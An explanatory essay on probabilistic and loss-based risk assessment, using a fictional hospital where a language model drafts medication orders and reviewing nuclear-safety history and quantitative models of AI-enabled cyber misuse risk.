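# Probabilistic and loss-based risk assessment of AI systems, and assurance of whole systems

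## Likelihoods, losses, components and systems

Assessing the risk of an AI system means finding out what harm it could do and judging whether people can accept it. Most of the methods come from older fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers have long disagreed about whether to estimate how likely an accident is or to start from unacceptable outcomes and work back to the conditions that would allow them. They have also disagreed about how much an assessor learns from testing a part on its own when people will use it inside a larger system. Both disagreements have carried over to AI, where the part is usually a model and the larger system includes the staff, the other software and the place where they all work.

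In a fictional hospital, with invented figures, a language model drafts medication orders. The model processes a doctor's note and the patient's record, then drafts an order with a drug, a dose and a schedule. A pharmacist approves the draft or sends it back. Before giving the drug, a nurse does a bedside check, scanning the patient's wristband and the medicine's label to confirm that both match the order. The model drafts 1,000 orders a day, and about 1 in 1,000 has a dose high enough to injure someone. In separate drills, pharmacists caught 19 out of 20 such orders. Nurses caught half, because the bedside check mostly shows whether the medicine matches the order and gives little evidence of whether the order itself is appropriate.

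### Losses, hazards and failures

A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders have declared unacceptable. The hospital might list two losses, the death or injury of a patient and a leak of patients' records. This usage comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) lets stakeholders include the loss of anything they value, such as a mission or a reputation. International standards define harm more narrowly. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which committees follow when they draft safety standards, limits it to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. Under that definition, a patient's injury is both a loss and a harm, while a leaked record is a loss but counts as a harm only if it leads to such injury or damage.

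A hazard is a state of the system that, together with unfavourable surroundings, leads to a loss. In the hospital, one hazard is that a patient is receiving a drug at a dose above the safe maximum. A robust patient may survive this and a patient with failing kidneys may die, and the hospital cannot control how healthy its patients are when they arrive. Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses because designers can control the state of their system, but only some of what turns that state into a loss. Their example is a nuclear plant, whose engineers can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot control the wind. They also require that a hazard be a state the system should never enter. "A patient is receiving a drug" is not a hazard, even though it could end in a death, because a hospital has to give patients drugs. "The model misread the note" is a possible cause of a hazard,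 and an analyst who starts there will tend to miss the other causes.

Older usage of "hazard" is looser. The ISO/IEC guide defines a hazard as any potential source of harm, which includes the morphine in the cupboard. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the example of the ocean, which poses a great risk to someone in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on a liner.

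*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a software-engineering standard in defining failure as the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. A hazard can arise without any failure. Suppose the model drafts an order at nine o'clock from a correct list of the patient's drugs. At noon a doctor starts the patient on a blood thinner. At one the pharmacist approves the draft on a screen that still shows the nine o'clock list, and at two the nurse correctly confirms that the patient and medicine match the order. The patient is now receiving two drugs that together cause bleeding, although everyone and everything has worked as the hospital specified.

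Leveson and Thomas describe a real case of this kind, the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. This behaviour was expected but was left out of the software requirements, so the software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface.

### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the definitions in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. A random hardware failure results from degradation of the hardware and happens at an unpredictable time, although such failures occur at predictable rates across many parts. The battery in the nurse's scanner will fail this way. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and only a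 change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can eliminate it. For example, if the model turns "1.0 mg" into "10 mg" whenever the note is a faint photocopy, a new server will not fix the error, and anyone can reproduce it with another faint photocopy. According to the standard's notes, engineers can quantify random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but not systematic ones, because the events that lead to systematic failures are hard to predict.

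It is harder to classify a pharmacist's failure to notice an overdose at the end of a night shift as random or systematic. Ladkin explains "random" in IEC 61508 as "your kit breaks", and the standard classes every other failure of a safety-related system as systematic, with human error among the causes. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary that reproduces a 2013 ISO report on reliability, classes human lapses from stress, tiredness or lack of attention as random, and says their probability may be predictable. Leveson and Thomas are stricter, arguing that neither software nor people satisfy the assumption of chance behaviour that a failure probability needs. Whether the hospital's figure of 19 in 20 for its pharmacists is a legitimate input to a calculation or a category mistake therefore depends on whose definitions the assessor adopts.

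The model gives dangerous doses at a steady rate of 1 in 1,000, which looks like a random failure, but nothing in the model has worn out. The IADC Lexicon entry defines a systematic failure as one that happens with probability 1 once certain conditions hold. On that view, the error rate depends on how often those conditions occur. If faint photocopies trigger the error and one note in a thousand is a faint photocopy, the model errs on one note in a thousand. If a clinic with an old copier then joins the hospital, the rate goes up although the model has not changed. Many language models sample their output, so the same note can give a right dose on one run and a wrong one on the next, but that tendency is still a product of training, and only a change to the model or its use will remove it. Khlaaf argues that measuring the safety of software through random failures is technically infeasible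 and does little to uncover the design problems behind them. The photocopy example suggests a slightly weaker conclusion, that the hospital can measure an error rate but has no grounds to assume the rate will hold at another hospital or next year.

IEC 61508's definitions date from 2010. A 2025 draft of the next edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, adds definitions that cover artificial intelligence.

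### Risk

The ISO/IEC guide defines risk as a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The probability includes people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance to avoid or limit the harm. The same wrong dose therefore poses a lower risk in a hospital that keeps an antidote on every ward. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values.

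Kaplan and Garrick break risk down into three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \ldots, N$$

One line of the hospital's table would be an overdose that gets past both checks. If there is one dangerous draft a day, the pharmacist misses 1 in 20 and the nurse misses half of those, this would happen about nine times a year. That estimate assumes the nurse catches the same share of drafts the pharmacist missed as nurses caught in the drills. The harm could range from a longer hospital stay to death.

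The guide's word "combination" leaves open how to combine the two quantities, and many assessors simply multiply them. Kaplan and Garrick call this misleading. Suppose ordinary dosing slips cause the hospital's patients to spend a total of 100 extra days in bed almost every year. Suppose also that a corrupted drug table has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each year and would cause 10,000 extra days. Multiplication gives 100 days a year for both, but no hospital director would treat them as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick propose keeping the scenarios separate and plotting the probability of damage at least as great as each level, which produces a curve instead of a single number.

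They also separate two meanings of "probability". They call the outcome of repeated trials a frequency, and use "probability" only for a measure of confidence. To give an event a probability of 0.632 is to be as sure of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. Missing data is therefore no reason to avoid probabilities, since their purpose is to express incomplete knowledge. Under IEC 61508, statistics cannot give an accurate rate for systematic failures. Someone who accepts this can still state a degree of belief, but whether that number deserves any weight in a decision is a harder question.

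A second ISO standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) does not use this definition for AI because it concerns an organisation's own goals more than the safety of everyone else. Most of the safety literature does not use it either.

### What "loss-based" means

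A loss-based analysis begins with stakeholders naming the losses they consider unacceptable. The analyst then asks which states of the system could produce those losses and how the system could get into those states. This requires no probability estimates, because the definition of a hazard assumes the worst surroundings, regardless of how often they occur. The analysis can still account for severity, because stakeholders can rank the losses. Kaplan and Garrick come close to this concept of a hazard in a footnote, where they use the term for the pairs of scenario and damage that remain when the probabilities are removed from their triplets.

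The term "loss-based" is easy to misread because "loss" has other meanings in AI. In machine learning, a loss function measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones, and training adjusts the model to reduce that number. A model with a very low training loss can still contribute to a patient's death, which is a loss in the sense meant here. Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is one risk an assessor might consider. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) both use STPA to study it, but an assessor could equally well try to estimate its probability.

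Financial loss models use probabilities as well as losses. FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), used mostly to express cyber risk in money, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. A typical result would be a 50% probability of losing more than $100,000 in the next twelve months. Multiplying average frequency by average magnitude gives an expected loss per year. Losses in money can also be estimated without probabilities, though. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires both an expected loss and a "stressed loss", which is the loss under one stated scenario that is severe but plausible.

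An assessment can include likelihood without using numbers. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, points out that a qualitative assessment can state its result in adjectives, such as a "small" risk. An assessor who calls an overdose "unlikely" has judged its likelihood, though vaguely.

### Two separate choices

An assessor can decide whether to use likelihoods without deciding how much of the system to look at. It is easy to confuse the two decisions by associating likelihoods with components and losses with whole systems. Leveson and Thomas encourage this when they describe the traditional approach as dividing a system into components, calculating the probability that each will fail, and combining the results.

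| | With likelihoods | Without likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| **One component** | Measured failure rate of a part. *Hospital: the share of the model's drafts that contain a dangerous dose.* | Failure modes and effects analysis without rates. *Hospital: a list of the ways a draft can be wrong, with the effect of each.* |
| **Whole system** | Probabilistic assessment of a whole plant. *Hospital: the chance per year that an overdose gets past both checks and injures a patient.* | STPA. *Hospital: the conditions in which approving a draft is unsafe, such as a drug list that has changed since the model drafted the order.* |

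Two cells in the table need explanation. Failure modes and effects analysis examines how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Leveson and Thomas group it with the methods that calculate failure probabilities, while *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists it among the qualitative ones. Analysts use it both ways, so the table specifies "without rates". A whole-plant assessment gets many of its inputs from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which it links using fault and event trees (diagrams of how failures combine and what follows from them). Critics can fairly say that it is still built from components, but its result describes the plant as a whole.

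Khlaaf's position shows that the choices can be made independently. She rejects component techniques for AI and wants assessments of the whole system in a stated setting, which seems to place her in the bottom right of the table. Yet her risk index multiplies the probability of a hazard by its severity, even though she also says that the novel failures of AI systems are hard to quantify with the methods engineers use for control equipment. Assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a stated use, can draw on evidence from any of the four cells.

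The traditions behind the table were developed for different kinds of machines. Failure rates suit hardware, where engineers know what a part should do and can record how long it lasts. Probabilistic assessment of whole plants came out of nuclear power. Garrick later traced it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, and to studies of the Zion, Indian Point and Seabrook plants in the early 1980s. STPA draws on systems theory, which engineers developed after the Second World War and first applied to the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. Leveson and Thomas accept that studying parts separately worked well enough for older electromechanical systems, but argue that software has since made it possible to build systems whose accidents come from interactions between parts that have not failed.

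## How probabilistic risk assessment works and the case for it

Probabilistic risk assessment is a way to fill in Kaplan and Garrick's table of scenarios, probabilities and damage for a system that has had few or no serious accidents. Because there are too few accidents to estimate their probability directly, engineers calculate it from smaller events that they can count, such as a pump failing to start. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) sets out the procedure in five steps. Analysts define the end states they want to avoid, list the disturbances that could lead to each, trace the sequences of events from disturbance to end state, estimate the probability of each sequence, and rank the sequences by expected frequency.

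### Event trees

An initiating event is a disturbance that leads to an end state unless a safeguard stops it. To draw an event tree, analysts start with one initiating event and add a fork for each safeguard, with one branch if it works and one if it fails. Every path through the tree is a scenario. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch on the path, given the branches before it.

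In the hospital, the initiating event is a draft with a dangerous dose, and the safeguards are the pharmacist and the bedside check. Suppose the hospital now uses the model only on wards that produce 200,000 orders a year, and has given its nurses a table of maximum doses. Nurses who check an order without knowing what a pharmacist thought of it now miss 10% of dangerous doses instead of 50%. The model still drafts a dangerous dose in 1 of 1,000 orders, or 200 a year, and pharmacists still miss 5% of these doses.

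| Path through the tree | Calculation | Orders a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist catches the dose | 200 × 0.95 | 190 |
| Pharmacist misses it, nurse catches it | 200 × 0.05 × 0.90 | 9 |
| Both miss it | 200 × 0.05 × 0.10 | 1 |

If the two checks are independent, one harmful order a year reaches a patient.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The event tree needs a failure probability for each safeguard. Where nobody has a record of the whole safeguard failing, analysts work the probability out with a fault tree. They put one undesired event at the top and trace its causes backwards, joining them with gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while any one of them is enough for an OR gate. For two events the formulas are:

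$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Here $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ has happened. If the events are independent, it equals $P(B)$, and the AND gate's probability is $P(A)$ times $P(B)$. When the probabilities are small, the last term of the OR formula is tiny, so analysts usually drop it and add the two probabilities.

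Suppose a pharmacist misses a dangerous dose either by overlooking it (4%) or because the maximum dose on the pharmacist's screen is wrong (1%). The OR gate combines these into a probability of 0.04 + 0.01 − 0.0004, or about 5%. A nurse misses the dose about 10% of the time, either by overlooking it (9%) or because the maximum in the table the nurse uses is wrong (1%).

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that together cause the top event but would not if any one of them were removed. The hospital's tree has four, each containing the dangerous draft, one reason for the pharmacist to miss it and one reason for the nurse to miss it.

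| Minimal cut set (each with a dangerous draft) | Harmful orders a year |
|---|---|
| Pharmacist overlooks the dose, nurse overlooks it | 0.72 |
| Pharmacist's maximum is wrong, nurse overlooks the dose | 0.18 |
| Pharmacist overlooks the dose, nurse's maximum is wrong | 0.08 |
| Both maximums are wrong | 0.02 |

On these figures, the hospital should work on improving attention rather than on correcting the maximum doses, because wrong maximums in both places account for one harmful order in fifty years.

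### Common causes and dependence

That advice fails if the pharmacist's screen and the nurses' table take their maximums from the same database. One wrong entry then defeats both checks, so a dangerous draft plus a wrong entry is a minimal cut set. It produces 200 × 0.01 = 2 harmful orders a year. The double oversight still adds 0.72, so the total is about 2.7 instead of 1, and the database moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Separate drills would not reveal the problem, because pharmacists tested alone would still miss 5% and nurses 10%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason.

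Checks can also depend on each other without sharing any equipment. A nurse who sees a pharmacist's approval may assume that someone better qualified has already verified the dose. If approval makes nurses miss 50% of the dangerous doses that reach them, the result is 200 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 5 harmful orders a year. Nurses still miss only 10% of dangerous orders that nobody has approved, but every order they see on the ward has been approved. An assessor who multiplies 5% by 10% has used $P(B)$ where the formula requires $P(B \mid A)$, and underestimates the number of harmful orders by a factor of five. To measure $P(B \mid A)$, the hospital would have to give nurses dangerous orders that carry a pharmacist's approval and count how many they miss.

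### From scenarios to losses

The assessor still has to say how bad each outcome is. Suppose that, of the harmful orders, 80% keep a patient in hospital for 5 extra days, 15% for 30 days and 5% for 200 days. With frequencies $\varphi_i$ and damages $x_i$, the expected loss is

$$E = \sum_i \varphi_i x_i$$

At one harmful order a year, this comes to 0.8 × 5 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.05 × 200 = 18.5 extra days a year. The unit depends on the inputs, so damage in euros gives a risk in euros per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes.

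Kaplan and Garrick's curve, known as an exceedance curve, adds up the frequencies of all losses of size $x$ or more:

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_{i:\, x_i \ge x} \varphi_i$$

The hospital can expect a loss of 5 days or more once a year, 30 days or more once in five years, and 200 days once in twenty years. If approval sways the nurses, the whole curve rises fivefold, and the 200-day injury comes once in four years. In both cases the 200-day injury accounts for more than half of the expected loss, which can't be seen from the original average of 18.5 days a year alone. When the curves of two designs cross, neither design is riskier at every size of loss.

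A single curve still suggests that the assessor knows the frequencies. Kaplan and Garrick therefore give each scenario a probability distribution over its possible frequencies, which produces a family of curves. For example, the assessor is 90% confident that losses of a given size occur no more often than the 90% curve shows. An assessor who thinks there is a 10% chance that approvals sway the nurses should report that the hospital probably has one harmful order a year but may have five, because the average of 1.4 describes neither case.

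### The Reactor Safety Study

A 1957 US government report, WASH-740, estimated the worst that a large reactor accident could do, but experts at the time did not think anyone could estimate the probability of one. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen of MIT to direct a study to estimate that probability. The commission wanted to use the study to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. About 60 people worked on the study for three years and spent about four million dollars, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it as WASH-1400, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

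American commercial reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, so the team had no core melts to count. It used event trees to define thousands of accident paths, and fault trees, with data on pumps, valves and operator errors, to estimate how often each safety system would fail. It then combined the possible radioactive releases with weather records and census data, working through 140,000 combinations. The team put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its estimates of the deaths that would follow within about a year form an exceedance curve:

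| Early deaths | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 (the largest value reported) | about 1 in a billion |

The executive summary gave a 1 in a million chance per year that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people, and compared this with the chance of a meteorite doing the same. It gave the uncertainty as a factor of 5 either way for the probabilities and a factor of 4 for the consequences.

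The comparisons provoked years of argument, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included both critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method of fault and event trees sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that it had "greatly understated" the error bounds. Much of the data was thin. The study's team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to a hundred, without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them. But they also gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as operators had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which made the estimates too pessimistic.

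The review's harshest passage is about a common-cause failure. Control rods shut a reactor down, and the team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would fail together. It took the chance of one rod failing as 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance for three is $10^{-12}$. If all of them fail in 1% of the cases in which one does, the chance is $10^{-6}$. The team did not know which was nearer the truth and took the geometric mean:

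$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this step "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the same two numbers is about 500 times as high, and the team had no evidence that favoured one kind of average over the other. The hospital assessor who cannot say whether the answer is one harmful order a year or five has the same problem on a smaller scale. For such cases, the review group advised reporting the bounds, provided they are narrow enough to be useful, and carrying them through the rest of the calculation. It also preferred to use evidence where there was any. NRC staff had counted one shutdown system found out of order in 659 reactor-years, and from this derived a failure probability four to five times the study's.

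The industry disputed part of the verdict. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the Lewis Committee's criticisms with those of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, and concluded that the study's average risk was most likely too high by a factor of 12. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. The two sides disagreed about the direction of the error, but both found the stated uncertainty too small.

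### How the regulator came to use it

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The commission also supported wider use of probabilistic assessment. Staff could use it to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis of any decision.

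Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began with a routine disturbance, became a small loss of coolant when a relief valve stuck open, and grew worse when operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had named routine disturbances, small coolant losses and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. The accident supports the team's ranking of scenarios, but a single accident provides almost no evidence about whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right.

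The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) traces the accident's influence up to 1995, when the commission adopted a policy of using probabilistic assessment in all its regulatory work, as far as methods and data allow. The policy kept the older deterministic rules, under which a plant must withstand a fixed set of severe accidents. In 1998 the NRC issued formal guidance on how plants could use risk estimates to justify licence changes. Apostolakis, who served on the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, calls the arrangement "risk-informed, not risk-based", meaning that the estimates are one input among several and never decide a question alone. The NRC still describes its regulation as a combination of calculated probabilities and engineering judgment.

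### The defenders' case

Apostolakis argues that probabilistic risk assessment is useful because it changes what engineers work on. Before the Reactor Safety Study, nuclear experts believed that core damage was extremely unlikely and would always be catastrophic. The study estimated that core damage was much more frequent than they had expected, and found that many core melts would do little harm outside the plant. It also identified a path that traditional analysis had missed, by which radioactivity could bypass the containment building.

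His second case is the space shuttle's auxiliary power units. Engineers using failure modes and effects analysis had listed 313 scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. A probabilistic study then attributed 99% of the chance of losing the crew or vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which were not on the critical list. The 99% is an output of the model and could be wrong, but an engineer could check the two missing scenarios without relying on any of the model's numbers. At an incinerator for chemical weapons in Tooele, Utah, analysts found during construction that vapour could build up and ignite in a furnace airlock, and the builders added a vent.

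The same arithmetic shows what a safeguard is worth. If the hospital has five harmful orders a year, retraining the model to halve its dangerous drafts would prevent 2.5 of them. Hiding the pharmacist's approval until the nurse has finished checking would prevent four, if it makes the checks independent again, and would probably cost less. Kaplan and Garrick think such comparisons are the whole purpose of estimating risk. They argue that nobody rationally accepts a risk for its own sake, so a risk is acceptable only as part of the option with the best mix of costs, benefits and risks. Even a small risk is therefore unacceptable if the hospital could cheaply remove it. The option of not using the model also needs to be assessed, because doctors write wrong doses too.

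A calculation also gives critics something definite to attack. Lewis and colleagues observed that the control-rod formula caused more uproar than any other statistical issue in the study because it was so well defined mathematically. In arguments over matters of judgment, each side could only tell the other it was wrong. Critics need to be able to read the calculation, though, and the review group found the Reactor Safety Study as a whole "inscrutable". In 2000 an NRC advisory committee defended the method against the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, in NRC's *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*. The committee conceded that the group's author had to work from summaries because the full assessments were not available to him.

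Estimates can also change with experience. Kaplan and Garrick use Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the credence given to each possible frequency by how well that frequency predicted the evidence:

$$p(\varphi \mid E) = \frac{p(\varphi)\,p(E \mid \varphi)}{p(E)}$$

Their example is a turbine that shuts down unexpectedly. The starting credence $p(\varphi)$ comes from general engineering knowledge and the record of similar plants, and the evidence $E$ comes from the plant's own record. The hospital's assessor began with a 10% credence that approvals sway the nurses. Suppose the hospital then finds four harmful orders in its first year. Finding four is about eleven times as probable if the true rate is five a year as if it is one, so the credence rises from 10% to 56%. That gives the hospital good reason to test its nurses on approved orders long before it has enough cases for ordinary statistics.

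Apostolakis acknowledges that analysts handle human error poorly once an accident is under way, especially when operators do something that makes it worse, and that they have no way to include an organisation's safety culture. He praises analysts for not assigning failure rates to software on dubious assumptions, and in 2003 he still left software to traditional safeguards such as extensive testing. Applying the method to a language model therefore goes beyond what one of its leading defenders recommended at the time.

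Apostolakis also answers critics who point to bad predictions. Old studies had put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000 flights, and two were lost in the first 113. He replies that an early probabilistic assessment gave a range of 1 in 230 to 1 in 76, with 90% confidence. The observed rate of 1 in 57 is somewhat worse than that range, but two losses are too few to refute it. He adds that the older studies probably never had a rigorous peer review, and that no assessment should influence a decision without one. Rob Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, objects that defences of this kind rely on telling good assessments from bad ones, and that reviewing them is a "black art". The Reactor Safety Study gives his objection some support, since its draft drew about 90 letters of comment and the control-rod formula still reached the final version.

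### Scenarios that nobody listed

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected, more basically, that the list of possible accidents is endless and any analysis is finite, so even careful analysts may miss dangerous ones. The Reactor Safety Study admitted that its list could not be proved complete. Lewis and colleagues agreed that completeness is impossible in the mathematical sense, and asked instead for reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. They were not convinced that the study had met this standard for fires and earthquakes.

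Kaplan and Garrick concede that no analysis can list every scenario, but they reject the conclusion that society should therefore not build reactors. The alternatives also have risks that nobody has listed, so the objection applies to every option. They propose adding a category called "other" to the table for all the scenarios not yet on it. The assessor gives this category a frequency and updates it on evidence, as with any other line. The evidence is that no such scenario has happened yet, because if one had, it would be on the list.

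Suppose an assessor thinks that unlisted accidents with the model might happen at a hospital once in 10 years, once in 100 or once in 1,000, and considers all three rates equally likely. The average rate is about once in 27 years. Twenty similar hospitals then use the model for a year without such an accident. Under Bayes' theorem, the probability of the "once in 10 years" rate falls from 33% to 7%, and the average rate falls to about once in 85 years. The accident-free year does little to distinguish between the two rarer rates, so the result still depends heavily on the assessor's initial probabilities.

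This reply is better than it may look, since it turns a vague worry into a number that others can dispute. But each line of Kaplan and Garrick's table also needs a figure for the damage, and years without an accident can't be used to estimate how bad the first one would be. The twenty hospital-years of evidence also go out of date when the system changes, for example if the supplier replaces the model.

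## Probability estimates made for AI risks

Nobody can count the attacks that criminals will carry out with next year's AI models the way a hospital can count its model's dangerous drafts, and records of past attacks rarely show how much of the work AI did. Developers have therefore mostly measured what a model can do and promised extra safeguards once it passes a set level of capability. This approach doesn't estimate how much harm to expect or how much of it the safeguards would prevent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposed a six-step way to estimate the harm. The method uses Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios, probabilities and damages, but many of its inputs are experts' judgments about what a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) implies for each step of an attack.

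### Scenarios and the formula

The analyst starts by choosing scenarios. Murray and colleagues define each one by who attacks, whom they attack and how. For cyber crime, their categories gave 560 combinations. They kept those that were common in past records, plausible for the attacker, and likely to change if the attacker had AI. They concede that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, but expect new ones to be a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

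The next step is to break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate. For deliberate misuse there are four:

$$R = N \times A \times P \times D$$

$N$ is the number of groups that attempt the attack, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes per year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the average damage when it does. $R$ is then the expected damage per year. An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, so

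$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

where each $p_i$ is the probability of completing step $i$ given that the earlier steps worked.

The analyst estimates all of these first for a world without AI, as a baseline, and then for attackers who have an AI model. The increase over the baseline is called uplift. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups try to extort money from hospitals.

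| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$23.8 million** | **2.4** |

No single quantity rises by more than half, yet the expected damage more than doubles. An assessor who looked at one capability at a time could find each change tolerable and miss the total increase. Errors also multiply, so if all four estimates are 1.5 times too high, the result is about five times too high.

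Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide an attack. Short, specific steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But experts estimating a narrow step may each picture a different way of carrying it out, so the product of their estimates may not correspond to any feasible attack. A list of specific steps also leaves out routes that an expert might consider when judging the attack as a whole.

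### A test with false estimates

The baseline comes from crime statistics, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews it. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind them. They had raised one from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. He found another, raised from 70% to 90%, "a little high". When he reviewed the third, which they had cut from 90% to 25%, he replied that the step would not hold attackers up much.

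Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks, but their test is too weak to establish this. They had warned the expert that the scenario might contain false values, which gave him a reason to look for them. They report his comments only on the three false values, so readers cannot tell how often he objected to genuine ones. The test also covered only the baseline, for which some historical data exist, and not the estimates of what AI adds, which are based on much less data.

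### From benchmark scores to probabilities

A key risk indicator is a measurable fact about an AI system that gives indirect evidence of one of the quantities in the formula. It could be a benchmark score, the result of red-teaming (experts trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model), an incident report, or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive, but both are expensive and their results apply to one model that will soon be out of date. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model.

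Experts link the benchmark score to the quantity being estimated. The analyst picks about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts imagine an AI model for which that is the hardest task it can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate how likely a criminal group with full use of that model would be to complete a given step of the attack. The analyst interpolates between these estimates. When a new model comes out, the analyst can look up its score and read off the estimate without consulting the experts again.

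Murray and colleagues collect the answers with a procedure called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their disagreements and estimate again, without having to reach a consensus. The analyst combines the second-round estimates. Each expert can spend up to a month working part-time on one risk model.

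### Distributions and simulation

The analyst then turns each expert's range into a probability distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which can lean towards either end but never goes below 0 or above 1. For numbers of attackers and sums of money they use a related distribution called PERT. If its lowest value is $a$, its most likely value $m$ and its highest $b$, its mean is

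$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

For an expert who thinks 100 groups is the most likely number, but whose distribution runs from 50 to 300, the mean is 125.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each distribution, applies the formula, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's distributions, so an expert who expects attackers to do well on every step contributes some very high totals. Mixing experts within a run would partly cancel out their differences and make the result look too certain.

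The spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year. Kaplan and Garrick's exceedance curve would show the chance of a single ruinous year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate the total where rare, enormous losses matter most, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

### Nine kinds of cyber attack

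*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. The attackers range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state unit that steals weapons designs. The scenarios assume that attackers have unrestricted use of an AI model and that defenders do not adapt.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals steal files, lock them and demand payment. This one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, for ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert then checked the model's uplift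 estimates for implausible values.

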